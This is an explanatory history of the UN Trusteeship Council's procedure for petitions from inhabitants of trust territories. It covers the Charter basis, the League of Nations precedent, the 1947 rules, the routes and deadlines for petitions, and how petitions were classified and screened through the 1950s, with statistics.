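# The petition procedure of the UN Trusteeship Council for inhabitants of trust territories

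## Trust territories and the origin of the right to petition

After the Second World War, the United Nations supervised the government of eleven territories in Africa and the Pacific through the international trusteeship system. A state, called the administering authority, governed each trust territory under an agreement with the UN. The Trusteeship Council, a UN organ whose members were states, reviewed the work of the administering authorities. It relied mainly on their annual reports, on visiting missions (small groups that it sent to the territories), and on petitions. A petition was a request or complaint about a trust territory, written or oral, that the Council accepted for examination.

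The Council dealt with 1,668 petitions in its first fourteen sessions, from 1947 to 1954, according to *Article 87*, the United Nations' study of its own practice in those years. Most petitioners lived in the territories. Some wrote about lost property, wages, a prison sentence or a refused scholarship. Others represented political parties, tribal organizations or trade unions and asked for self-government or the union of two neighbouring territories.

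| Region | Trust territory | Governing state |
|---|---|---|
| East Africa | Tanganyika | United Kingdom |
| East Africa | Ruanda-Urundi | Belgium |
| East Africa | Somaliland | Italy |
| West Africa | Togoland under British administration | United Kingdom |
| West Africa | Togoland under French administration | France |
| West Africa | Cameroons under British administration | United Kingdom |
| West Africa | Cameroons under French administration | France |
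| Pacific | Nauru | Australia |
| Pacific | New Guinea | Australia |
| Pacific | Western Samoa | New Zealand |
| Pacific | Pacific Islands | United States |

These eleven were a small part of the colonial world, because no territory came under the system automatically. The UN Charter, negotiated at San Francisco in 1945, left it open to former League of Nations mandates, territories taken from enemy states in the war, and any colony that a colonial power chose to submit. Gilchrist (1945), in *Colonial Questions at the San Francisco Conference*, thought it unlikely that a colonial power would volunteer a colony, and none did. Ten of the eleven had been mandates; the other was Somaliland, a former Italian colony. Australia had proposed stricter supervision and a way to place colonies under trusteeship without the colonial power's consent, but the conference kept the system voluntary. For all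 other colonies, the colonial powers accepted a general obligation under the Charter to promote the inhabitants' well-being and develop self-government, but the only mechanism supporting it was a requirement to send the UN statistical and technical information.

The equal division of seats on the Council also protected the administering states. Under Article 86 of the Charter, half the members administered trust territories and half did not. The Trusteeship Council's *Report to the General Assembly* (1947) lists the members for the first session. Australia, Belgium, France, New Zealand and the United Kingdom sat as administering authorities. China, the Soviet Union and the United States had seats as permanent members of the Security Council without a trust territory, and the General Assembly elected Iraq and Mexico for three years to make the halves equal. When the United States took on the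 Pacific Islands, it became an administering authority, and the Assembly had to elect further members to restore the balance.

Decisions required a majority of the members present and voting. When all ten members voted, a proposal needed six votes, so either the five administering authorities or the five non-administering members could block it by voting together. If one member abstained or was absent, five votes were enough to pass it. The inhabitants of the territories held no seats.

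### The wording of Article 87(b)

Under Article 87(b) of the UN Charter, the General Assembly and, under its authority, the Trusteeship Council may "accept petitions and examine them in consultation with the administering authority". Scartozzi (2017) notes in *Decolonizing One Petition at the Time* that this is the Charter's only provision on petitions. The Council therefore had to work out almost everything else in its rules of procedure.

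The word "may" allows two UN bodies to take up petitions but does not require them to take up any particular one. Nothing in the article entitles an inhabitant of a trust territory to a hearing or an answer. Any assurances petitioners had came from the Council's own rules, which it could change.

The Charter empowered the Council to "accept" petitions and set no conditions on who could submit them or how. At the first session, most members of the Council wanted equally broad rules, and it agreed to take written and oral petitions from both inhabitants and outsiders. France declined to discuss petitions from German nationals, citing the Charter's article on former enemy states, but the Council examined them anyway.

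Those petitions also show the limits of the Council's power to "examine". Twenty-three of the first petitions came from German and Italian residents or former residents of Tanganyika, or from people who had taken up their cases. They wanted the Council to stop the British authorities from deporting them, or to let them return. The Council examined the petitions, approved the general British policy and decided that it did not need to act. It did record British assurances that the authorities would exclude nobody solely for their nationality, that most of the Italians could stay or return, and that families would remain together. The article does not use a verb such as "decide" or "order" that would have let the Council overrule an administering authority.

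The Council could also investigate a petition by sending a mission to the territory. When leaders in Western Samoa petitioned for self-government, New Zealand, the administering authority, proposed that the Council first send a mission there. The Council agreed and postponed its discussion of the petition's substance until after the visit.

The last phrase, "in consultation with the administering authority", let the governing state take part in examining complaints against it. The article gives the state no veto, but the state had several chances to influence the outcome. In the Tanganyika case, the British government sent written comments, later called observations. It also appointed an official, Arthur Hilton Poynton, as a non-voting special representative to answer the Council's questions. The Council then invited the British representative to meet with the four-member committee that drafted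 its conclusions. Article 87(b) does not provide for consulting the petitioner.

In practice, consultation could become a precondition for examining a petition. A later instalment of the United Nations' *Article 87*, on practice in the 1960s, records that the Council left 295 petitions unexamined at its twenty-fifth session, in 1960, because no special representatives from the territories concerned were present. The Soviet representative argued that the Council should have dealt with them anyway. At the next session, the Council left five more unexamined because the administering authorities' observations had not arrived. No rule allowed an administering authority to stop a petition, but it could delay one if its representative was absent or its observations were late.

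### Petitions under the League of Nations

The UN built on earlier efforts. European powers had made promises about the welfare of colonized peoples at conferences in Berlin in 1885 and Brussels in 1890, but Koreshi observes in *The Trusteeship System* that they created no higher authority to which anyone could appeal when a power broke its promises. The League of Nations, founded after the First World War, came closer to creating one. Under its mandates system, states known as mandatories governed former German and Ottoman territories and reported to the League. A body of experts, the Permanent Mandates Commission, examined the reports and advised the League's Council.

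At first the mandates system had no procedure for petitions. The League's Council introduced one on 31 January 1923 to make supervision more effective. Inhabitants of a mandated territory had to send petitions through the mandatory's local administration, which was usually the government the petition was about. The mandatory had to forward each petition to Geneva and could add its comments.

Petitioners could not speak before the Mandates Commission either. The International Court of Justice's *Admissibility of Hearings by the Committee on South West Africa* (1956) recounts that members of the Commission thought an oral hearing would in some cases be useful, perhaps indispensable, for finding out whether a petition was well founded. They put the matter to the League's Council in 1926, without a firm recommendation. The Council consulted the mandatory powers, all of which objected, and on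 7 March 1927 it decided to leave the procedure as it was. The rapporteur had said that the Council could decide on an exceptional procedure if the usual means failed to produce the necessary information, but the Commission never granted a petitioner a hearing.

The disagreement had been public. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that the League's Council and the Commission were in dispute over hearings and over a detailed questionnaire for the mandatories. It also reported on a resolution of confidence in the Commission, which observers expected to settle the dispute for a time. In the British parliament, a member asked what the Council had concluded about hearings, and the government replied that the existing practice would stand (Hansard, 1927).

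The League's procedure relied on the mandatory power to forward petitions, which failed in the case of South West Africa. South Africa held the mandate for the territory, never placed it under trusteeship, and refused to forward petitions to the UN. The UN committee responsible for the territory had to write an alternative rule allowing it to receive them without South Africa's help. In 1956, the International Court of Justice advised by eight votes to five that the General Assembly could also authorize this committee to hear people who had already petitioned in writing. The Court rejected the argument that hearings would burden the mandatory power, reasoning that a governing state has an interest in having claims against it tested before a supervisory body relies on them.

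### What changed between 1945 and 1947

The right to petition had rested on a League of Nations resolution until the San Francisco conference wrote it into the UN Charter, a treaty. A Preparatory Commission of the states that had signed the Charter drafted detailed rules in 1945, and UN officials proposed revisions shortly before the Council first met. The United Nations' *Suggested Revision of Provisional Rules of Procedure* (1947) contains both the draft rules and the proposed revisions. Under the draft, petitioners no longer had to go through the administering authority and could write directly to the UN Secretary-General. The Council could also hear oral petitions. The officials suggested that visiting missions should be able to accept petitions during their visits, which would help people who could not easily send a letter to New York.

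The Council took these changes seriously. It spent most of seventeen meetings on its rules and adopted them unanimously in April 1947.

Much of the League's practice survived. The governing state still commented on each complaint and sent a representative to explain its position. The Secretary-General was to tell petitioners what the Council had decided, a practice the officials openly borrowed from the Mandates Commission. The supervising body still had no means of enforcement. The new system was more political in one respect: members of the Mandates Commission had sat as individual experts, whereas members of the Trusteeship Council represented governments, half of which had trust territories of their own to defend. Gilchrist called trusteeship a modern adaptation of the mandates system with safeguards against some of its weaknesses. That seems a fair description of the petition procedure,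 since the main improvements were to the ways a complaint could reach the Council.

### The General Assembly and the Security Council

Article 85 of the Charter placed ordinary trust territories under the General Assembly's authority, with the Trusteeship Council assisting it, and Article 87 gave both bodies the power to accept petitions. The Assembly left nearly all petitions to the Council but pressed it over how it handled them. As the number of petitions grew, the Assembly asked the Council in 1950 to consider a permanent committee on petitions. The Council postponed the question. The Assembly then recommended such a committee, and the Council set one up in 1952.

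The administering authorities held half the votes in the Council but were a small minority in the Assembly, where every UN member had a vote. Petitioners who expected little from the Council could seek a second hearing in the Assembly's Fourth Committee, which dealt with trusteeship and colonial questions. Scartozzi notes that the Assembly sometimes heard petitioners before the Council had considered their case.

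The Pacific Islands were the only trust territory designated as a strategic area, a status that the Charter allowed a trusteeship agreement to confer. Article 83 assigned all UN functions in strategic areas to the Security Council, where the United States had a veto. The Security Council was to use the Trusteeship Council's help on political, economic, social and educational matters, subject to security considerations. The trusteeship agreement also let the United States decide how far Article 87 applied in any area it closed for security reasons. By the end of 1954, the United States had set no such limits.

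Islanders could therefore petition the Trusteeship Council much as other inhabitants did, but its reports on them went to the Security Council. The United Nations' *Article 83*, a study of practice in the 1970s, reports that the Trusteeship Council examined 53 written petitions and heard 50 petitioners. Many of the petitions concerned war damage, land in military use, or the resettlement of Bikini and Enewetak, atolls where the United States had conducted nuclear tests. The Council took note of the petitions in batches, referred petitioners to the American observations where there were any, and adopted no resolution on the substance of any petition. The Security Council took no action on the Trusteeship Council's reports. By the 1970s few territories remained under trusteeship and only a handful of states sat on the Trusteeship Council, so these results are a poor guide to the busier 1950s.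 In 1976 the Trusteeship Council voted three to one, with the Soviet Union opposed, to stop reporting on the territory to the General Assembly, on the ground that Article 83 of the Charter required a report to the Security Council alone.

### The stages of a petition

For most of the 1950s a written petition from an ordinary trust territory passed through these stages:

1. **Dispatch.** The petitioner wrote to the Secretary-General, handed the petition to a visiting mission, or sent it through the administering authority.
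2. **Classification.** Any message about a trust territory was a communication. UN officials and the Council's committees sorted out the specific petitions, which contained requests or complaints seeking action by the Council, from the general petitions, which concerned wider problems already before it.
3. **Observations.** The administering authority had an opportunity to reply in writing.
4. **Committee examination.** From 1952 the Standing Committee on Petitions, with three administering and three non-administering members, examined each specific petition and drafted a resolution. After the Council abolished the committee in 1962, it did this work itself.
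5. **Decision.** The Council voted on the draft resolution. It considered general petitions together with the territory's annual report or another item on its agenda.
6. **Reply.** The Secretary-General informed the petitioner of the outcome.

A petitioner could also ask to speak in person, before the Council or before the Fourth Committee.

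## Who could petition, about what, and by which route

Almost anyone could petition the Trusteeship Council. The United Nations' *Rules of Procedure for the Trusteeship Council* (1947), which the Council approved on 23 April 1947, opened the procedure to "inhabitants of Trust Territories or other parties" (rule 77). The other parties could be people or organizations anywhere in the world. Petitions could be written or oral (rule 78), and a written petition could be a letter, telegram, memorandum or any other document (rule 79). The rules did not require a particular language or number of signatures. Petitioners did not have to complain to the local government first, but the Council would normally refuse a dispute that belonged in the courts.

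The main restriction, set by rule 76, was that a petition had to concern the affairs of a trust territory or the operation of the trusteeship system. A resident of Kenya, a British colony outside the system, could therefore petition about neighbouring Tanganyika but not about Kenya. Rule 76 also kept the word "may" from Article 87(b), so the Council was permitted, but not required, to accept petitions.

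### How the Council settled the rules

Petitions began to arrive before the Council had rules for them. On 27 March 1947 its President, Francis Sayre of the United States, proposed that small committees study the first ones while the Council worked on its procedure, but the Council decided to settle the rules first. Each committee would have included the state that the petition concerned. The United Nations' *Fourth Meeting* (1947) records the replies to Sayre's proposal the next morning. Iraq thought that three members were too few to represent both administering and non-administering states. New Zealand, which was facing the Western Samoan petition for self-government, objected to any study of a petition's substance before the administering authority had given its views. China saw the committees as a way to find out which petitions made a case for action, and added that the Council might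 sometimes want to hear the petitioner too. Belgium pointed out that the Council had not yet decided which petitions were on the agenda, or whether people could submit them until the last day of the session.

Nine states took part in the discussion. The Soviet Union sent no representative to the first session, according to a United Nations membership record (2021), so the five administering authorities outnumbered the other four members. The five did not argue as a bloc, and Belgium and the United Kingdom gave some of the sharpest warnings about the conduct of colonial officials.

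The United Nations' *Fifth Meeting* (1947), the record of 31 March, shows that no member wanted to exclude petitions from outside the territories. Members disagreed over how to stop worthless petitions from crowding out the rest. Ryckmans, the Belgian representative, thought it unacceptable that anyone on earth could put any question on the Council's agenda by calling it a petition. France proposed a committee to separate petitions sent through the territorial administrations from those sent another way, and to advise the Council on which to refuse. Australia suggested that the Council delete valueless petitions from its agenda. Sir Carl Berendsen of New Zealand wanted the right of petition to be as liberal as possible, but warned against lending weight to "the lunatic fringe" and against weakening the administering power, whose authority could be fragile. The Council eventually provided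 for a committee, with half its members from administering states, that could make a preliminary examination of petitions without judging their substance.

Berendsen also noticed that the definition of a written petition in the UN officials' draft was circular. It covered any document received from a petitioner, but only a petition could show who was a petitioner. Rule 79 as approved avoids this problem by defining a petition by its subject.

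Oral petitions caused more difficulty. Poynton, for the United Kingdom, wanted to hear only people who had already petitioned in writing. He argued that UN headquarters was so far from most of the territories that speakers would mostly come from pressure groups that might not represent the inhabitants. Belgium wanted an exception for people who had a good reason for not writing. New Zealand and France insisted that the administering authority should know the content of an oral petition in advance, and the United States wanted the Council to remain free to decide whom it heard. Under the approved rules, speakers normally had to submit a written petition first, with exceptions if the Council and the administering authority knew the subject beforehand.

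### Three routes to New York

Sayre wanted petitioners to have a choice of routes, all ending with the UN Secretary-General. A petition addressed to Sayre himself arrived on the day of the debate, and he told the members he would hand it over at once.

Under rule 82, a petitioner could write directly to the Secretary-General without informing the local administration. Rule 85 then required the Secretary-General to circulate the petition promptly to the Council's members, which included the governing state. That government would normally ask its officials in the territory for their comments. According to Ryckmans, in the case of Ruanda-Urundi the UN Secretariat would inform the Minister for Colonies in Brussels, who would inform the Governor. The direct route therefore did not keep a complaint from local officials, but its advantage was that the UN had the text before they saw it.

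Iraq defended this route most strongly. Its representative, Khalidy, said that nobody who wants to accuse Mr X hands the accusation to Mr X. He asked why there should be a Trusteeship Council if inhabitants had to bring their complaints against the administering authorities to those same authorities. Ryckmans disagreed the next day, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Meeting* (1947). He thought that bypassing the administering authority would show distrust and might cause friction.

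A petitioner could also submit a petition **through the administering authority**. Rule 83 required that government to send it promptly to the Secretary-General, with or without comments, or with a note that comments would follow. This route could expose the petitioner most, since local officials might learn of the complaint before anyone at the UN did. Ryckmans, who had long administrative experience, some of it in Ruanda-Urundi, twice warned that officials might use any delay to press a petitioner to withdraw.

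Poynton explained why delay was likely. A petition handed in at Dar es Salaam, the capital of Tanganyika, would pass through the Colonial Office and the Foreign Office in London before it reached the British delegation in New York. British colonial governors also normally attached an analysis of the facts and a recommendation. Poynton conceded that if a time limit ran only from a petition's arrival in London, a suspicious person could say that the local administration was free to "fool about" with it for years. Australia wanted a fixed period for forwarding petitions, but Rule 83 requires only that they be forwarded "promptly". If an official did not forward a petition, the Secretary-General would not know that it existed unless the petitioner wrote again.

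Petitioners could hand a petition to a visiting mission. Members disagreed most about this route, which had no precedent under the League of Nations. Belgium suggested that the visitors could direct petitioners to the right government office. The United Kingdom wanted missions to take complaints to local officials first, because many small matters could be settled in a week or two without involving the UN. As an example, Poynton described a complaint he had heard in 1937 as secretary to a commission of inquiry in Trinidad. A man had told him that the oil companies would not let him strike, but the man had no job and had walked about forty miles to apply for one so that he could strike.

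Mexico replied that a matter of little importance to the government might be very important to the inhabitants, and that petitions were their only way to be heard directly by the Council. China considered the missions the most useful of the three routes, since many people in some territories lacked the schooling to draft a petition and send it in the prescribed way. Australia wanted the Council to receive a full report even on complaints that a mission had settled locally.

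Rule 84 allowed visiting missions to accept written petitions, subject to any instructions from the Council. The mission had to send each petition promptly to the Secretary-General and a copy to the "competent local authority". France had asked for the copy requirement, partly to save time, because the mission might then collect the administration's comments on the spot. The rule made no exception for petitions about the officials who would receive the copy. Handing a petition to a mission was the only route on which the rules themselves required the UN side to inform the local administration, although some petitioners may have believed it was the safest.

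| Route | First recipient | How the local administration learned of the petition | Start of the two-month notice period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly to the Secretary-General | UN officials in New York | Usually from its own government | When the administering authority received it from the Secretary-General |
| Through the administering authority | Local officials or the home government | Immediately, if the petitioner submitted it locally | When local officials or the home government received it |
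| Visiting mission | Members of the mission | From the copy required by rule 84 | When the administering authority received it from the Secretary-General |

### Circulation before the government's reply

The members also had to decide whether to see a petition before the administering authority had answered it. Australia, Belgium and France wanted the petition and the authority's comments to circulate together, and New Zealand was inclined to agree. Berendsen said the governments on the Council would otherwise be like judges who heard only one side of a case for weeks. Ryckmans said he had formed a false idea of the first petitions because they came without comments, and he would rather have received them later.

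Mexico answered that the Security Council circulated one state's complaints against another, on matters of peace and security, before the accused state could respond. The United States observed that petitioners could give their text to the newspapers in any case, and that the petitioner might be the one at a disadvantage because the latest document usually makes the strongest impression. Sayre trusted the members, as experienced men, to reserve judgment, and suggested that the Secretary-General could at first send petitions to them alone. The United Nations record of 1 April shows that Australia then accepted early circulation of the text alone, but not of any supporting statement.

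Rule 85 required the Secretary-General to circulate written petitions promptly, and he did not have to wait for comments. This was probably the most valuable protection petitioners obtained in the debate. Once a petition reached New York, other governments knew what was in it, and an administering authority could no longer suppress it by failing to reply.

### The timetable

France proposed giving administering authorities three months to comment. Iraq thought two was enough, and China warned that with only two sessions a year, a three-month delay could easily set a petitioner back half a year. The next day Sayre suggested giving governments two months before a petition went on the provisional agenda, which meant they would have it at least three months before the session opened. China still found this rather long. Ryckmans replied that two months was the least a government could reasonably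 need, and that few courts heard a property case so quickly. Rule 86, as approved, gave governments less time than Sayre had suggested. A petition would normally go on the agenda of a regular session if the administering authority had received it at least two months before that session.

The second session opened on 20 November 1947. If the Council applied its new rules to the letter, the calendar for that session would have been as follows:

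| Date in 1947 | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 September | Last day for the administering authority to receive a petition |
| 21 October | Notice of the session due, with the provisional agenda and a list of petitions |
| 6 November | Written observations due, "wherever possible" |
| 20 November | Session opens |

A government that received a petition on the last possible day had 47 days to prepare its observations. The fourteen-day deadline was meant to give the other members time to read them. The rules set no penalty for missing it, and in later years the Council postponed petitions when the observations had not arrived.

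The choice of route could decide which session considered a petition. Suppose two people in Dar es Salaam each finished a petition on 10 September 1947. One gave hers to a government office that day, within the deadline. The other posted his to New York, which took ten days, and the Secretary-General's copy took four more to reach London. Under rule 86, his petition's date of receipt was 24 September, four days too late. The next regular session was due in the second half of June 1948, so his petition could wait about nine months. Petitioners who avoided the local administration bore the risk of slow post, and the administering authority itself reported to the Secretary-General the date from which the notice period ran.

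The Council could consider a petition submitted after the deadline if the administering authority agreed to shorter notice, or if the Council decided, in consultation with that authority, that an exceptional case was urgent. It could also take up a late petition at a special session. By 1952 the Council had moved its regular sessions to January and June, according to the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure of the Trusteeship Council* (1952). With a two-month notice period, the cut-off dates fell in November and April.

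### Practical barriers and anonymous petitions

The generous rules on who could petition did little for people who could not write or did not know the procedure existed. China and Belgium both raised this problem in general terms. Language was another obstacle. The Council's official languages were Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, and its working languages were English and French. The 1947 rules provided for interpreting speeches and translating the Council's own records and resolutions. They did not prohibit petitions in languages such as Swahili or Samoan, but did not guarantee that these would be translated.

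The debate of 31 March contains no documented case of intercepted post or of reprisals against a petitioner. Ryckmans's warning about pressure to withdraw was an informed prediction. The Council was still drafting its rules, so the absence of cases is little evidence of what happened afterwards. The only practical problem that a member reported from experience affected a government. Poynton had seen two of the Tanganyika petitions in London the day before he left, and saw the others only after he reached New York.

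A petitioner who feared retaliation might have preferred not to sign. The 1947 rules on petitions did not mention anonymous petitions, and an unsigned letter about a trust territory fitted the wording of rule 79, which did not require a name. But other parts of the procedure assumed a known sender. Rule 93 required the Secretary-General to inform petitioners of the action taken on each petition, which he could not do without a name and address. Ryckmans also complained that he could learn nothing about a petitioner's character from a petition without comments, and he expected the administering authority to supply that information. The rules did not allow petitioners to give their names to the Secretary-General in confidence, so those who signed had to assume that the government they were complaining about would read their names.

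## How petitions were screened and classified

By 1956 the Council's rules provided for unsigned letters, which went into the same class as petitions about general problems. The Council did not normally examine anything in that class individually.

In 1947, rule 85 required the Secretary-General to circulate written petitions promptly to the Council's members. The version in the June 1956 edition of the rules kept this requirement for petitions containing "requests, complaints and grievances seeking action by the Trusteeship Council". A separate paragraph covered unsigned letters, as well as petitions on general problems that the Council had already taken decisions on. For a long petition, the Secretary-General was to circulate a summary first, and the full text only if the Council or its President wanted it. He was not to circulate "manifestly inconsequential" petitions, but he had to give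 members a list of them with a summary of their contents.

Whether the administering authority had to respond to a petition depended on the petition's class. Under rule 86, as it stood in 1956, the authority had three months to send "complete and precise" written observations on a specific petition. It did not have to send observations on a general petition, or on a message circulated only for information, unless the Standing Committee on Petitions chose to examine that message individually.

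### The tests

The rules did not set an order for the tests, but the sorting worked roughly as follows:

1. If a message was manifestly inconsequential, the Secretary-General listed it and did not circulate it.
2. If a message asked the Council for nothing, or went back over a petition that the Council had already examined, it was for information only. The Secretary-General circulated it under rule 24, and the Council normally took no separate decision on it.
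3. If a message raised general problems on which the Council had already taken a position, it was a general petition. The Council considered it with the territory's annual report or another agenda item. Unsigned messages received similar treatment.
4. Any other request or complaint was a specific petition and went through the full procedure, from the government's observations to a Council vote.

The Council could also declare a petition of any class inadmissible under rule 81. By 1958 it had decided that petitioners should be told of such a ruling and the reason for it.

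The Standing Committee could move a message up to individual examination, and the Council could do so if the committee refused. But administering and non-administering states held equal numbers of seats on both bodies, and a proposal failed if the vote was tied twice. A message that started in one of the lower classes therefore tended to stay there.

### Courts and legislation

Under Rule 81, a petition was normally inadmissible if it challenged a judgment of a competent court in the territory or brought the Council a dispute that such a court could decide. This kept the Council from becoming a court of appeal, though the word "normally" left it some discretion.

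The rule made an exception for petitions arguing that a law was incompatible with the UN Charter or the trusteeship agreement, even if the courts had already applied that law. For example, a farmer who lost his land under a local ordinance and then lost in court could not ask the Council to reverse the judgment, but he could ask it to consider whether the ordinance violated the trusteeship agreement.

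Leaving disputes to the courts competent to hear them was sensible in principle, since the Council had no means of hearing witnesses in a property case. However, the rule favoured petitioners who knew how to frame a grievance as an attack on a law, and many petitioners wrote about a particular field or arrest. A court's competence was the only test, so the rule made no exception for people who could not afford to go to court or did not trust courts run by the government they were complaining about.

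### How officials applied the tests

Until 1957, UN officials made the initial classification and the Standing Committee reviewed it. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Summaries of Petitions and Communications Circulated by the Secretary-General* (1955), a list that officials prepared for the committee, gives the reason for each decision.

Some messages needed no further examination. For example, a Mr Weber wrote that his child had recovered from a two-year illness and that the British consulate in Zurich was delaying his marriage to the child's mother. Officials noted that the Council had already examined his petition.

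Other decisions are harder to defend. The Union Démocratique des Femmes Camerounaises, a women's organization in French Cameroons, sent the UN a letter addressed to the mayor of Yaoundé, protesting that women had to pay for permits to sell fruit and vegetables in the market. Another letter, to the French high commissioner, complained that a Catholic mission had taken three villagers' property and created a state of civil war in the village. Officials classed both letters as not requesting UN action. That was literally correct, but it meant that people who complained to their own government and copied in the UN could lose the individual examination they might have had by writing to the UN directly.

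Officials could also classify a petition as general when its complaints were specific. The inhabitants of the village of Songmpeck wrote that priests and "Colonialists" had seized property, and that children between ten and fifteen could not attend school. Officials classified this petition as general because the Council had already considered such problems in the territory.

Petitioners usually had little reason to dispute the government's observations until the Council had relied on them, and by then the case was closed. The Council had advised Pierre Simon Tchalle, also of French Cameroons, to take a compensation claim to the competent court. He wrote back that the court said to have ruled on his claim had "never existed". Officials put his letter among those about petitions already examined, but suggested that the committee might reconsider it. J. J. Amoa of British Togoland denied a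 statement in the British observations about a teacher's lecture. Officials noted that he offered no new evidence and did not suggest reconsideration.

The line between the lowest classes was not very firm either. The 1955 list places a repeated claim by a man from Tanganyika to his "Kingdom" under rule 24, but the Standing Committee classed another repeated claim, to rule the "Bungodimwe Kingdom", as manifestly inconsequential (UN Trusteeship Council, 1961).

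### The backlog and the 1957 review

The Council examined 956 petitions individually in 1955 and 1956, more than half as many as in its first fourteen sessions combined. It still fell behind, and the United Nations study of those two years reports that it carried forward 219 petitions from its agenda in the summer of 1956. Much of the growth came from political campaigns in West Africa. A visiting mission to the two Togolands in 1955 received more than 200,000 communications, and more than 33,000 came from French Cameroons.

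The UN received another 4,508 communications between the beginning of January 1957 and the opening of the Council's session in March, according to the United Nations' *Artículo 87*, the Spanish edition of its study covering 1957 to 1959. The Council asked India and the United States to study them, then appointed Belgium, Guatemala, Haiti and Italy to review the whole procedure. The four countries submitted their *Report of the Committee on Procedures regarding petitions* (1957) in June, and on 8 July the Council set up a two-member Committee on Classification of Communications.

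The new committee took over the initial sorting, with the help of UN officials, and reported to the Standing Committee. The Council created it for one year, without changing the rules of procedure, and renewed it in 1958 and 1959. The Council also told the committee to go back over the petitions already waiting for examination.

### Merging petitions into one document

The committee could combine petitions when an unusually large number arrived on the same subject. The United Nations study describes two methods, one for general petitions and one for specific petitions.

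For general petitions from one territory, the committee prepared a single summary, arranged by subject, with the authors' names and the dates and places of origin. For specific petitions about the same incident, it produced a single document that quoted the petitioners' own words on the facts. This document saved the Council paper and time, but the administering authority, which received it with three typed copies of every petition, still had to send its observations.

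Many petitions mixed political demands with a particular grievance. If a petition mentioned an incident mainly to support a broader complaint, the committee could class the whole petition as general. It had to check whether the Council had already examined a petition about that incident and, if so, add a footnote citing the earlier document. Members of the Council and the Standing Committee could consult all the originals, and either body could have any of them reproduced separately.

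The UN Trusteeship Council's *Fourteenth Report of the Committee on Classification of Communications* (1958) covers 772 communications. The committee's members, then the United Kingdom and the United Arab Republic (the union of Egypt and Syria), classified 82 as specific, 675 as general and 15 as information under rule 24.

Nearly all the general petitions came in two batches, of 550 and 121, which concerned the British and French Cameroons and closely resembled 2,143 earlier ones. The committee issued each batch as one document. It did not merge the petition of a man who said that the Cameroons Development Corporation had dismissed him without a gratuity after 24 years' service, or that of a woman who said that Nigerian women obtained market licences more easily than Cameroonian women. Merging the mass petitions probably made such individual complaints easier to find.

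The same report shows how merging and classification could also weaken a complaint. The committee put 53 petitions about repression in French Cameroons into one document. The representative of the United Arab Republic objected that the rule for merging did not apply because the petitions described different incidents. Another petitioner accused France of genocide and reported that the authorities in French Cameroons censored the post. The committee classed this letter as general, so France did not have to answer the claim about censorship, even though censorship could make it unsafe for inhabitants to petition the UN.

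### Results from 1957 to 1959

The committee submitted nineteen reports between July 1957 and August 1959. The table shows how the committee sorted new communications and what it recommended for the older petitions.

| Classification | New communications | Older petitions |
|---|---|---|
| Specific petition | 1,148 | 173 |
| General petition | 11,784 | 333 |
| Information under rule 24 | 691 | 78 |
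| Manifestly inconsequential | 16 | None |
| Inadmissible under rule 81 | 555, included in the classes above | 547 |
| Total | 13,639 | 1,131 |

About 86 per cent of the new communications were general and 8 per cent were specific. Very few were inconsequential, so the flood of worthless petitions that members had worried about in 1947 had not occurred. The Standing Committee changed the committee's classification of only three communications, all from the rule 24 class, and recommended examining them individually.

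The figures for the backlog of older petitions are more troubling. The UN had already circulated all 1,131 of them, of which 1,068 concerned French Cameroons. After the re-sorting, only 173 still qualified for individual examination. The Council had reclassified or refused the other 85 per cent.

The Standing Committee debated these recommendations on 13 December 1957. Its administering members were France, Italy and the United Kingdom, and the others were China, India and the Soviet Union. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Summary Record of the Four Hundred and Sixty-Second Meeting* (1958) records repeated objections by the Soviet representative, Bendryshev. He pointed out that the 333 petitions due to be classified as general also contained specific complaints. He was willing to leave them in the general class if the committee examined those complaints, either alongside other petitions on the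 same subject or separately. His proposal lost by three votes to two, with one abstention.

Bendryshev also asked why the Council should not consider the 78 petitions moved to rule 24. Smolderen of Belgium, speaking for the Committee on Classification, said that some were addressed to officers of the General Assembly and that classifying them under rule 24 got them to those officers faster. Bendryshev replied that the UN had published the petitions long before, so speed was no longer a reason.

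The largest group was 545 petitions that the committee wanted to declare inadmissible; two petitions from Togoland brought the total to 547. Bendryshev said the 545 petitions raised serious questions about land alienation and human rights, and that some demanded independence or the release of political prisoners. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Petitions Circulated Under Rule 85 and Communications Circulated Under Rule 24* (1958) shows that the Standing Committee approved the recommendation to declare them inadmissible by three votes to one, with two abstentions. The Council later accepted the recommendation.

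Many of the 545 may have been claims for compensation. In its November 1958 report, the Committee on Classification cited this decision as a precedent when it recommended refusing fourteen claims for property lost in disturbances in French Cameroons. A court could in principle decide such claims. Rule 81 is a much weaker reason for refusing a demand for independence, which no court in the territory could have granted.

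### What the running totals show

The UN counted petitions that the Council examined individually separately from those that were general or unsigned. The cumulative totals changed sharply after 1956.

| Count up to | Examined individually | General or unsigned | Share examined individually |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1954 | 1,668 | 261 | 86% |
| August 1956 | 2,624 | 416 | 86% |
| August 1959 | 3,956 | 12,276 | 24% |

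Between the last two counts, the Council examined 1,332 petitions individually, about one in ten of those it dealt with. This share was lower than before mainly because of mass campaigns. Of the 12,276 general petitions, 10,236 concerned the two Cameroons jointly.

The method of counting also seems to have changed. The 1956 total of 416 cannot include the tens of thousands of communications that had already come from West Africa, whereas the later column covers both communications and petitions. Comparing the two totals therefore overstates the growth in what people sent.

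The figure of 1,332 petitions examined individually should also be read with some caution, because the Council dealt with 841 of them at a single session, in the summer of 1959. The Soviet representative said that over 700 petitions from French Cameroons, on which the Council adopted resolutions at that session, had not really been examined. France replied that it had looked into their subject matter and provided a special representative, and the chairman of the Standing Committee insisted that his committee had followed the rules.

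### The arguments over sorting

The members had argued over the principle in June 1954, before the largest campaigns began, when Syria asked the Council to examine individually every communication on a list that the Standing Committee had reviewed. According to the Council's *Trusteeship Council Fourteenth Session Official Records*, India supported the proposal and wanted the same procedure for all petitions and communications. Pignon, for France, said that the classes allowed the committee to cope with a formidable task, and that the documents it had set aside were of no significance. The proposal failed after two six-to-six votes. Explaining his vote against the committee's report, the Soviet representative said that the system kept the Council from acting on numerous requests and complaints. Pignon replied that he would not oppose a review of the committee's work, which he said would show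 case by case that it had good reason to set the documents aside.

Pignon's argument about workload became much stronger after 1956. At its 1955 and 1956 pace, the Council would have needed about twenty-five years to examine the 11,784 new general petitions individually. Many of them made nearly the same demands, and a separate resolution on each would have added little to a good summary. But the Council could have cleared the backlog of 1,131 petitions in somewhat more than two years at the same pace if no others had arrived.

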